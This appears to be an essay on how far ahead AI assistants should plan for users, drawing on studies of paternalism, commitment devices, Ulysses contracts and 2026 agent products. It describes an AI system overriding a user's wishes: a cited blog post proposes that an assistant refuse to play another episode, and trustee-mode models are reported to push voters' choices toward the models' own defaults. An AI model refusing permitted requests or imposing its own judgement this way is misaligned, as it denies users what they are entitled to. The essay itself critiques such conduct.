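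The design rules out several innocent explanations for removing an option. The architects' own pay didn't depend on these decisions. They could message the other participant or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove it to express an opinion. The other participant ranked all three plans without knowing which were available, so a restriction couldn't spare anyone the effort of resisting temptation.

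Architects still removed the least patient plan 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 45% set a minimum level of patience for at least one menu, while 38% never removed anything. When they restricted someone, they said 65% of the time that the person was better off for it, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, since the results don't fit the more obvious justification, present bias. In some rounds, the researchers delayed both payments by a week, which removes the pull of immediate money. The architects then became more patient in their own choices and correctly expected others to do the same. They still removed slightly more options in these rounds, although the difference was within the range of chance.

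More patient architects also demanded more patience from others. If architects had been guarding people against temptations they felt themselves, the less patient ones should have been stricter. Architects also wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did, so patient and impatient architects expected their limits to overrule people about equally often, even though the patient ones set stricter limits.

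They did take account of what people wanted, however. In another condition, they knew whether the other person was patient or impatient, and whether that person was happy about it. On average, they allowed impatient people who regretted their decisions about €0.31 less in early payment than impatient people who were content. An assistant could ask its user whether she regrets such decisions. If the traveller says she often wishes she had saved more, the assistant has a reason to mention the course again, but not to hold back the money.

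The experiment probably makes interference look better than it would in the travel example. Anyone who can borrow at an ordinary rate should prefer €15 in six months to €5 now and €1 later, so architects who removed the €5 plan were at least preventing a costly choice. A month in Lisbon isn't interchangeable with money in this way. If people impose their own patience even where they could give advice instead, the developers who choose an assistant's default horizon may do the same.

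### When a model judges someone's interests

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a comparable tendency in language models. They borrowed political theory's distinction between a *delegate*, who does what the people represented would do, and a *trustee*, who uses independent judgement about what would be best for them.

The researchers had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters, and four models voted on each voter's behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no. In one version, the trustees gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores, discounting each by a factor α per period of delay.

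The trustee voted for whichever answer had the higher total. Suppose yes scored 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the five later ones, while no scored 50 throughout. The trustee would vote no at α = 0 and yes at α = 1, by 340 to 300, with the vote flipping at an α of about 0.51. In the other version, the models gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied how much each score counted.

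Experts largely agree on some of the policy issues, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these, putting more weight on the long term generally brought votes closer to expert opinion. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. For the other policies, which were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the researchers compared the votes with each model's default answer, given with no voter in mind.

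| Contested policies | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

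Asking what was good for people in the long run therefore moved the votes towards the models' defaults. The shift was largest for Republican and poorer voters, whose predicted views differed most from those defaults. A trustee would often have overruled these voters, but rarely those who already agreed with the model.

The results on settled issues are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. Every model's default already matched expert opinion on all of them, so any drift towards the default would also have brought the votes closer to the experts. Distinguishing good judgement from this drift would require issues on which the model's default is wrong. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. Fulay and colleagues suggest repeating the study with real people and asking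 whether they would endorse this kind of reasoning once they understood the trade-off.

The $800 fee for letting the traveller's licence lapse resembles a settled issue, since the licensing body publishes it, but how much a year abroad is worth to her resembles a contested one. If an assistant concludes that she would be better off in the long run taking the course, it may therefore be mixing good information about fees and salaries with a general preference for careers over travel.

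### Whether any default is neutral about time

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that neutrality about people's choices is often impossible, so an assistant may not be able to avoid these problems by having no view about the future. People's preferences are often ill-formed, and default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence what they choose. Someone has to set those defaults, so in such cases "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". They conclude that institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open.

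More employees save for a pension when their company enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when it waits for them to sign up, so neither arrangement is neutral about the future. An assistant drafting an itinerary can't be neutral either, because it has to choose whether to spend all $12,000 this year or leave some, such as $3,000, for later years.

Dworkin replies that this uses "paternalism" too broadly. Thaler and Sunstein call an influence paternalistic if it aims to make people better off, whether or not it interferes with anything. He thinks they could replace the word with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. On his own definition, a warning label on a cigarette packet isn't paternalistic, because smokers remain as free as before. So even if every default influences the traveller, a default needn't be paternalistic, and the $12,000 itinerary is only a suggestion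 until the assistant spends the money.

An assistant can also ask the user before it plans anything, whereas a pension plan or a cafeteria must set some default, such as which dish comes first, and can't interview every customer. The wording of the question still matters, since "Shall I spend it all?" and "Do you want to keep some for later?" invite different answers. But the user can reply in her own words, and she may mention a consideration that neither wording suggested, such as a sick grandmother.

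When a choice is too small to ask the user about, the assistant still needs a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists favouring reversible actions among the ways a model should limit side effects, an aim it should balance against others, such as completing the task quickly and well. This is sensible, but a strong preference for reversible steps tends to postpone spending, because unspent money is easier to put to another use than a non-refundable ticket. An assistant could limit the delay by holding money only until a date the user knows about, and then carrying out her original request.

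Telling people about a default doesn't necessarily weaken it. Students in a cafeteria can see that the salad is at eye level without knowing that someone put it there to improve their diet. The cafeteria could be more transparent by telling them the purpose, and more transparent still by explaining why the placement works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a study of end-of-life care found that a default was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. Disclosure is valuable because it lets the traveller object, but an assistant shouldn't assume that disclosing a default has cancelled the assistant's influence.

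An experiment with pensions suggests how large that influence can be when the assistant only gives advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a performance-based bonus. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one recommended by GPT-4o, and could revise their allocation. Both models had used the same product information. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system but not which one.

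In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it didn't measurably improve their return for a given level of risk. If the same 37% held for travellers, and one assistant recommended keeping $3,000 while another recommended keeping nothing, their users' savings would differ by $1,110 on average.

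Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, but it made no detectable difference to how far they followed it. An assistant therefore can't assume that its reasons persuaded a user. The advice dates from spring 2024 and concerned a single decision, so the 37% may not apply to a current assistant that knows its user well. But the study shows that people who are entirely free to choose can still take quite different amounts of risk depending on which assistant advises them.

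### When asking becomes a burden

The assistant can't ask about everything, because people who face too many questions start approving them automatically. If the traveller reads only the first five questions her assistant asks each week, and the one about the $3,000 comes sixth, she will approve it without having read it. Asking too many questions therefore undermines the consent that distinguishes a proposal from interference.

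*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as "calibrated initiative". An assistant should consider its confidence, the stakes and whether the step can be undone when deciding whether to step in, how to do so, and how much control to leave with the user. The workshop's suggestions include interruption budgets, permission ladders and explanations of why the assistant is speaking up now.

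An interruption budget would make the assistant rank its questions. By the earlier estimates, asking about the course is worth far more to the traveller than asking about the suitcase, so only the course question belongs among the five. A permission ladder might let the assistant mention opportunities freely, prepare drafts once she has given general permission, and move money only when she approves the specific transfer. The assistant could also explain why a question can't wait, for example by saying "I'm raising this today because enrolment closes on Friday."

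Tests of proactive assistants show how hard it is to time an offer of help. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone on which an assistant watches what the user does and offers help. For instance, if the user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate texts that the soap has run out, a good assistant would offer to add soap. The assistant can only read information until the user accepts a proposal, and then it can act. The researchers tested seven models on 143 tasks, with another language model playing the user.

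The two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each succeeded about 42% of the time. Claude completed 61% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts but only 18% in all four. It made proposals on 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78% of them. GPT-5, which completed fewer tasks, made proposals on 28.1% of turns, and the user accepted 70% of them. Over 100 turns, that is roughly three unaccepted proposals from Claude and eight from GPT-5.

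Many proposals came too early. The assistant could read an email in full as soon as it arrived, while the user saw only a truncated notification. If the assistant immediately offered to schedule a meeting mentioned in the email, the user often ignored the offer and read the email first. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The better models also looked up more information before making a proposal.

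An assistant that plans years ahead has a similar information advantage. It may have worked out the case for the course before the traveller has even thought about January, so a proposal that seems obvious to the assistant could seem irrelevant to her. Giving her the figures and asking again in a week may work better than pressing for an answer.

The test provides little evidence about long horizons. Each simulation lasted at most ten turns, none of the tasks took several days, and developers have since released more capable models. The simulated users had instructions to reject vague proposals, but some real users would accept a proposal without checking it. For those users, a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the assistant had understood what they wanted.

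### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) asks it to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without imposing its own idea of what is good for people. Claude should draw on widely shared views of what makes someone a good presence in another person's life. On those views, flattery and manipulation are corrosive, paternalism and moralising are disrespectful, and supporting a person's growth is a form of care. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way. By analogy, it should say once that the trip leaves nothing for the course, and then book the trip.

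The constitution also accepts only reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless she has said that she wants to improve. Similarly, the traveller could let an assistant book her flights for the rest of her life and never regret it. But if she has said that she wants to get better at managing money, an assistant that silently keeps her within budget every month may be working against that aim, even though her finances look healthier. Preparing for her future can then mean doing less of the budgeting for her now.

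The constitution doesn't specify a period for long-term flourishing or how much weight to give it, so Claude could cite the same passage to justify mentioning a five-year benefit or a thirty-year one.

OpenAI commits to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit her. That rules out steering the traveller towards a course because it pays a commission, or prolonging her planning to keep her in the app. The commitment leaves open whether the model should consider her benefit over this year or over the next five. OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

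OpenAI describes two kinds of defaults that users can change. A model may adjust its tone or style based on hints in the conversation, but it should drop defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. OpenAI doesn't say which kind a time horizon would be. If hints were enough, several evenings of browsing hotels might lead the assistant to plan less far ahead without the traveller noticing. Requiring an explicit instruction would be safer, because she would know when the assistant had stopped considering later years. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

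Some researchers want assistants to go further and help people live well. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected human flourishing. They recognise that promoting flourishing could become paternalistic if a system hides its values, pushes users towards a narrow set of goals and calls the result benevolent. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. People who only want their instructions followed should be able to have that too.

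They leave much of the practical work open. They see the core problem as how a system could represent well-being as many different goods, with trade-offs among them, while people and communities keep control of what counts as an improvement. What makes a good life varies with culture, circumstances and stage of life, and researchers have not yet defined and tested suitable training targets. Time adds another difficulty. The traveller may count both adventure and security as part of a good life, but an assistant can't work out from a list of goods how much security at forty is worth a year of adventure now.

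It's also unclear how much a user authorises when she shares a goal. A 2021 blog post, AI Futures' *Protect Me From What AI Wants?*, suggests that a voice assistant should refuse to play another episode of a series and nudge the user towards bed, because sleep better fits her stated long-term goals. This would be guidance with her consent if she had asked for it. If she had only mentioned that she would like to sleep more, the assistant would have a good reason to remind her of the time, but she wouldn't have authorised it to refuse her request.

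## Requests to be held to an earlier decision

A user can also ask an assistant to refuse her later requests. Suppose the traveller sets aside $3,000 in January for the course, which she has to pay for in June, and writes, "Don't let me spend the course money, whatever I say in March." In March she is in Lisbon and asks for the money so she can stay another month. She consented to a refusal in January but is now trying to withdraw that consent.

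### How removing an option can help

A present-biased person can gain from having fewer options, though someone who plans consistently never does. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) illustrates this with a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send, and every day he decided to send it the next day.

Suppose sending the package takes $30 worth of effort, each day of delay costs $5, and he has ten days to send it. Sending it on day 1 costs $35 in total. But if his β is 0.5, effort today feels twice as costly as effort later. On day 1, sending the package right away seems to cost $60 + $5 = $65, while sending it the next day seems to cost $30 + $10 = $40. Waiting looks $25 cheaper every morning until the deadline, so he sends the package on day 10, at a total cost of $80. In general, he waits whenever (1/β − 1) × c is greater than x,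 where c is the effort of sending the package and x is the cost of a day's delay.

If day 1 were the only day he could send it, he would do so and save $45. But the restriction would cost him money if circumstances changed. In Akerlof's story, a friend eventually offered to include the package in a larger shipment. If that offer had come on day 4 and saved him all the effort, waiting would have cost only $20, $15 less than sending the package on day 1.

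Procrastination does much more harm when the task gets harder with each delay. Even with no daily penalty for waiting, if the effort grew by half each day, Akerlof would still put the task off, and after ten delays he would face about 58 times the original effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever present bias multiplies the total effort this quickly, the project must contain a large version of the package problem, with many chances to finish now or wait. An assistant could therefore look first at tasks its user can keep postponing while the burden grows, such as an overdue tax return.

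Kleinberg and Oren study longer projects with a *task graph*, a diagram whose points represent stages of progress and whose arrows represent steps, each with a cost. At each point, the person calculates a total for every path ahead by adding the full cost of the next step to β times the cost of all the later ones. She takes the first step on the path with the lowest total, then calculates again. She gives up if the lowest total is more than β times the reward for finishing.

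In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16 units to her, and her β is 0.5, so she gives up if the remaining effort seems greater than 8. The table shows what she plans each week, with and without a rule that she must hand in one project by the end of week 2.

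| Start of | Best plan without the rule | Best plan with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | rest, then one project a week: 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5 | the same |
| Week 2 | rest, then both projects: 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 | one project now, one later: 4 + 4/2 = 6 |
| Week 3 | both projects: 9, so she gives up | one project: 4, so she finishes |

The rule removes one point from the graph, where she reaches week 3 with nothing done. It could also harm a student with no present bias. If illness made doing one project in week 2 cost 13, such a student would rest and do both projects in week 3, for a remaining cost of 10. Under the rule, her remaining cost would be 17, which is more than the course is worth, so she would drop out.

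The traveller's instruction prevents her from spending the course money in Lisbon. With her β of 0.5, she would otherwise spend it there, because the course's later income seems worth only about $2,579 to her. She would also keep putting off the course, so the assistant would have to enrol her on a fixed date as well as block the trip.

The assistant might not need to block anything if the traveller could pay in instalments. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that takes effort worth three quarters of its reward, and people whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of these people, 25% would complete the task in one step, 50% in two well-chosen steps and 63% in three. If the traveller paid for the course in two instalments of $1,500, the first would seem to cost her $1,500 + $750 = $2,250, and the second $1,500. Both are below $2,579, so she would pay them without anyone holding her to it.

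### When removing options backfires

People sometimes need an option they will never use. Kleinberg and Oren describe someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist, finds the work too hard, and ends up playing for pleasure. She is glad she learned, but she wouldn't have started if playing for pleasure had been the only possibility. A designer who removed the unrealistic option of a concert career would have kept her from learning to play.

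*How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) studies a supervisor who knows about a person's bias and wants her to complete particular tasks. In the paper's example, Alice, a doctoral student, has a β of 1/3 and values her degree at 24, so she gives up if the remaining cost seems greater than 8. Her three possible routes all begin with the same project.

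| Route | Costs of the projects | True total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 13 | 8⅓ |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 | 9⅔ |

Alice starts on A, switches to B after the first project and then to C, so her route takes the most work. Her supervisor, Bob, wants her to do the last project on B. If he leaves her only that route, it looks like too much work and she never starts. If he removes only the later part of C, she starts on A, switches to B and finishes.

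In larger projects, Bob would struggle to work out what to remove. Belova and colleagues prove that finding a small set of deletions that works is computationally hard, even when he cares about only one task, although it gets easier if every route is short. An assistant could handle one sum of money and one enrolment date, but it couldn't expect to find the right restrictions for a whole career. It would also need to know its user's β.

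### Who asks to be bound

A commitment contract removes some of a person's future options or penalises her for choosing them. Economists have often treated demand for these contracts as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest.

Participants chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The condition can't increase the payment, so it should appeal only to someone who wants a reason to go. The conditional contract was chosen by 64%, 49% and 32% of participants at the three thresholds, respectively. But participants could also choose to receive the $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% did so. About half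 of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often at the same threshold, though nobody can need both for self-control. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt some pressure to accept.

Participants had self-control problems. Without an incentive, they expected to make 11.5 visits but made 7.2. The researchers estimate an average β of 0.55, while participants behaved as if they believed theirs was 0.84. Yet whether participants accepted a contract was largely unrelated to either number. When the researchers showed some participants their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate future visits, demand fell by 8 percentage points for the contracts to go more often. People who understood their problem better were more wary of a contract that could cost them $80.

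The 12-visit contract increased visits by about 3.5 among people who wanted it and about 4 among people who didn't. But of those who chose a contract to go more often, 35% missed the target, and the researchers estimate that people who took these contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. A payment for every visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently.

In the experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers designed their own savings plans and chose their own penalties. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too weak to keep them saving. The way an institution offers a commitment also affects how many people take it up. According to *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 53% of pupils had a commitment device when the school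 enrolled them by default and 36% when they had to sign up, but having one didn't improve their behaviour.

The traveller's January message is therefore good evidence that she wanted a restriction, but weak evidence that she needs one. It carries slightly more weight because she wrote it unprompted and people are usually less willing to commit when their own money is at stake. Before agreeing, the assistant could show her how often she has kept to similar plans. It could also ask whether she would want a rule that forced her to spend the money on travel, because if she would, she may just like making resolutions.

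### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Psychiatry has the most direct experience with requests to be held to an earlier decision. A *Ulysses contract*, or self-binding directive, lets someone with an episodic illness consent in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse during an episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, defines it as a directive that she can't revoke in the circumstances for which she wrote it. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore his pleas to be untied.

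Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Among the 463 supporters who gave a clear reason, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Of the 65 opponents who explained their view, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, so the 77% may not represent people with the condition generally.

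These supporters wanted doctors to overrule a later change of mind only when it came during a recognisable state in which they lose the ability to decide. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compare Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and report that only the Netherlands has specific legislation. There, an independent physician must confirm that the person has mental capacity when she writes the directive. The directive must state when treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Scholten and colleagues hold that doctors may not override a refusal by someone who still has capacity, but capacity is hard to judge when the early signs of an episode appear.

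Some writers have also proposed Ulysses contracts for addiction. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that the person would probably be legally competent when someone enforced such a contract. The traveller in Lisbon would probably be legally competent at that point too.

### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

In dementia, the person who made the earlier decision usually won't return to judge it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that her earlier decision should still govern. (He is not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism.)

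Dworkin thinks we should respect even people's bad choices because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. He rejects the explanation that people generally know their own interests best, since we also respect choices that people themselves consider bad for them, as many smokers do. He argues that someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life in this way, so respect for autonomy doesn't require others to follow her present wishes. But the decisions she made while competent about her care in dementia were part of shaping her life, and she keeps a right to have others follow them. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*. He accepts that it can require doctors to deny life-prolonging treatment to a patient who now pleads for it, though he allows that other reasons, such as compassion, might lead them to treat her anyway.

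In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people tend to overestimate how much illness will reduce their well-being. Patients often adapt to lives they once dreaded, and many forget the values behind their directives. She wants doctors and families to consider how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would cause pain or distress.

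The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* discusses a 1993 book in which Dworkin argued that some interests don't depend on experience. A sailor may want his wooden boat to survive him, and people can still preserve it for his sake after he dies. A person's interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading could similarly outlast her ability to understand it. But the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska points out that a patient may be too confused to run her own life and still care deeply about her family. If a person's authority comes from having values, this patient still has it, and others should help her act on those values.

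Dworkin and Dresser disagree about people who have lost the capacity to decide. For someone who still has it, even Dworkin sides with the later request. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness, and who then pleads for one when he is about to die. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. They should refuse only if he has lost his capacity, for example because the accident that injured him also left him deranged. Dworkin thinks giving in to temptation can be an exercise of autonomy, and that confusing it with losing the ability to decide would be a serious mistake.

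### The request in March

If the traveller has simply changed her mind, then, the assistant should release the money. She may be present-biased, and she may regret it in June, but she is still in charge of her life. The best argument for refusing is that she foresaw this request and told the assistant to ignore it. If every later plea succeeds, she can't bind herself, which is also a loss of freedom. But the Jehovah's Witness foresaw his plea too, and he had far more at stake in keeping to his decision.

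New information makes the case for release stronger. Her grandmother may have fallen ill, the college may have cancelled the course, or an employer may have offered to pay for it. "Whatever I say in March" literally covers these cases, but she was probably thinking of temptation. Dworkin limits precedent autonomy to decisions the person actually made with their present circumstances in mind, and wouldn't let others extend those decisions by guessing what the person would have wanted. The assistant can ask what has changed, but she shouldn't need a good reason to get her own money.

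Loss of capacity could justify holding the money. She may be in a manic episode or very drunk, or somebody else may be using her phone. An assistant that sees only her messages can't reliably distinguish these cases from enthusiasm about Lisbon. But it can ask her again the next day, which would reveal many temporary problems.

### Four ways to handle revocation

The traveller and her assistant can agree in January on what will happen if she tries to revoke the instruction.

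| Design | If the request is a passing temptation | If she has a good reason | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | she may still spend the money | she gets the money at once | that she wrote the instruction |
| Cooling-off delay | it may pass before she gets the money | she waits, and prices may rise | that she agreed to the delay |
| Second person's consent | a friend may talk her out of it | the friend may be unreachable or disagree | that she chose the friend freely |
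| No release | she keeps the money for the course | she can't use it | that she is unable to decide now, and that the instruction covers this situation |

A reminder restricts her least. The assistant shows her the January message, asks whether she still wants the money, and does what she says. Scholten and colleagues report that friends and doctors can use a self-binding directive in the same way, to persuade someone to accept treatment voluntarily.

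A delay can help distinguish present bias from a real change of mind. If she has to wait a week for the money, the extra month in Lisbon is no longer immediate when she asks, so β halves its value too. She then compares $1,500 of travel with $2,579 from the course and doesn't ask. If the month were really worth $6,000 to her, she would count it as $3,000 and ask. This works only if a week is long enough for the trip to stop feeling immediate, which is doubtful if she is already in Lisbon. She could also get around the delay by requesting the money before she wants it, so a release should expire if she doesn't use it within a few days. The phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues relied on a similar delay of one day.

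A friend can notice things that the assistant can't, such as the traveller sounding unwell. But the friend may have interests of her own, particularly if she is waiting at home or hoping to share the flat in Lisbon. Scholten and colleagues list undue influence by relatives and professionals among the risks of self-binding directives. The traveller should be able to replace the friend, and the assistant should release the money if the friend doesn't reply within two days.

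An assistant needs much stronger evidence to refuse a request than to delay it, because a mistaken refusal costs more. Suppose that a delay costs her $100 when her request is sound and prevents half of the requests she would regret. A refusal prevents all of them but costs her $3,000 when the request is sound. Preventing a request she would regret is worth $2,158, the amount by which the course is worth more than the travel under her long-run preference. Delaying is then better than releasing the money at once if the chance that she would regret the request is more than about 8%. Refusing is better than delaying only if that chance exceeds 73%. Even a 90% chance wouldn't settle who has the authority to decide, since Dworkin would give the Jehovah's Witness his transfusion despite being confident that the man would regret it.

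She can also correct a mistaken delay by waiting, but an assistant that refuses her ignores the instruction that would correct its mistake. To justify refusing, it would have to establish that she understood the January instruction, that the instruction covers what has happened since, and that she can't decide for herself now. Dutch law requires an independent physician to assess capacity, and an assistant has less information than that physician. If only the assistant can access her account, a mistaken refusal could leave her abroad without money.

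If she wants a restriction she can't lift, she would do better to pay the college a non-refundable deposit in January, or put the money in a savings account that pays out in June. The assistant can explain the terms and set up either one. She would then know what breaking the commitment would cost, and the outcome wouldn't depend on how the assistant judged her state of mind. If the assistant holds the money itself, it should usually enforce no more than a reminder followed by a short delay. In January it should ask her how long the delay should be, which emergencies should cancel it, and what should happen to the $3,000 if the course doesn't run.

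## Lifelong and open-ended stewardship

The traveller's instruction about her course money covered five months, $3,000 and a single purpose. Some people may want to hand over much more, such as all their finances for the rest of their lives. *Stewardship* means managing someone's affairs over a long period using judgement rather than step-by-step instructions. An assistant that takes this on needs a planning horizon, and its user must still be able to stop it after ten or twenty years.

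### What a mandate leaves open

Mandates differ in their end date, budget, subject and right of exit, meaning how the user can stop the assistant and what she would lose by stopping. *A Reddit user gave an AI agent 6 months and $50,000* (Caswell, June 2026) describes a man using Anthropic's Claude to find him a wife. The table compares his request with two broader ones.

| Mandate | End date | Budget | Subject | Right of exit |
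|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a wife" | after six months | $50,000 | one search | he can stop and keep what is left |
| "Look after my finances for life" | her death | all she owns, unless she sets a limit | money | depends on who can use the accounts |
| "Run my life well" | none | none | everything | hard to use, since the assistant also affects whether she wants to leave |

Suppose a man gives an assistant six months and a fixed budget to find him a wife. The marriage may last fifty years, but an assistant that counted only the six months would favour whoever would marry him soonest and ignore the possibility of a divorce in the second year. A short task can therefore need a very long planning horizon. The deadline also distorts spending. Money left in the last week has no other use within the search, so the assistant might spend $10,000 on a slim chance of a match unless it counts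 unspent money as a benefit to him.

A user who asks an assistant to "look after my finances for life" sets no fixed end date, but she limits the task to her finances and can check much of the work. She can see whether the assistant paid her rent and filed her tax return, but it's harder for her to tell whether it was right to save $300 a month for her old age, because that depends on how much weight she gives to years far in the future.

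An assistant told to "run my life well" also has to decide what "well" means. It would do better to offer to take over a few areas, such as bills and travel, and ask the user about the rest.

A mandate can be open-ended without being lifelong. Someone who tells an assistant to keep an eye on her bills has set no end date, but she may cancel within a month. A lifelong mandate is meant to last until the user dies, so the user and the assistant have to plan for a time when the user can no longer give instructions.

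### The assistants released in 2026

Several companies now offer assistants that keep working between conversations. Meta (2026) launched one, Muse, in September. Once a user shares a goal, Muse helps her make a plan, then "advances the work on its own", even after she closes the app. This can include filling in forms and negotiating for her. Its tasks range from sending an email to creating a yearlong exercise plan or setting up a business, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026).

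Meta's ambitions are broader still and come close to "run my life well". Ortutay quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that will work around the clock to improve their relationships, health, career, finances and more.

OpenAI released its own agents, called dots, later the same month. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on and "built to handle everything". The user gives a dot goals and defines what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* said that they can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

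OpenAI's examples are more modest than that phrase suggests. A dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up, or that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and request a refund once she approves. The user benefits from these tasks within weeks. Helping with a small business and then continuing to look for customers is closer to stewardship because the work has no natural end.

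Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, lists other products competing for the same users: SpaceXAI's GrokBot, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and a start-up's assistant called Instinct. He thinks these products may succeed where earlier ones failed because they offer help before anyone asks, and that such offers keep people using a product after they run out of their own ideas. A user may therefore hand over more and more by accepting one reasonable offer at a time, without deciding to grant a broad mandate.

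Muse's controls mainly limit its actions and access. It asks before sending an email or making a purchase, and it shows the user everything it has done and plans to do. She chooses which services it can use and can disconnect them whenever she wants. A second agent, called the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. But Meta doesn't mention any date when Muse's access expires unless she renews it, so nothing prompts her to consider whether to stop using it.

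How a company earns money from an assistant can also affect the assistant's horizon. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Platformer. With a hypothetical 2% cut, Meta would earn $240 if the traveller spent all $12,000 this year. If she kept $3,000 for emergencies, it would earn only $180 until she spent the rest. This gives Meta a reason to prefer users who consider only this year, though it doesn't show that Muse encourages spending.

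### Long service with short plans

An assistant can serve someone for life without planning a lifetime ahead. It could instead make a new one-year plan each January. Holtman sees three safety advantages in such short-range planning. People who oversee the agent have less to interpret, because it never starts a long-term plan. Mistakes in its goals about the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people had to fight it, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

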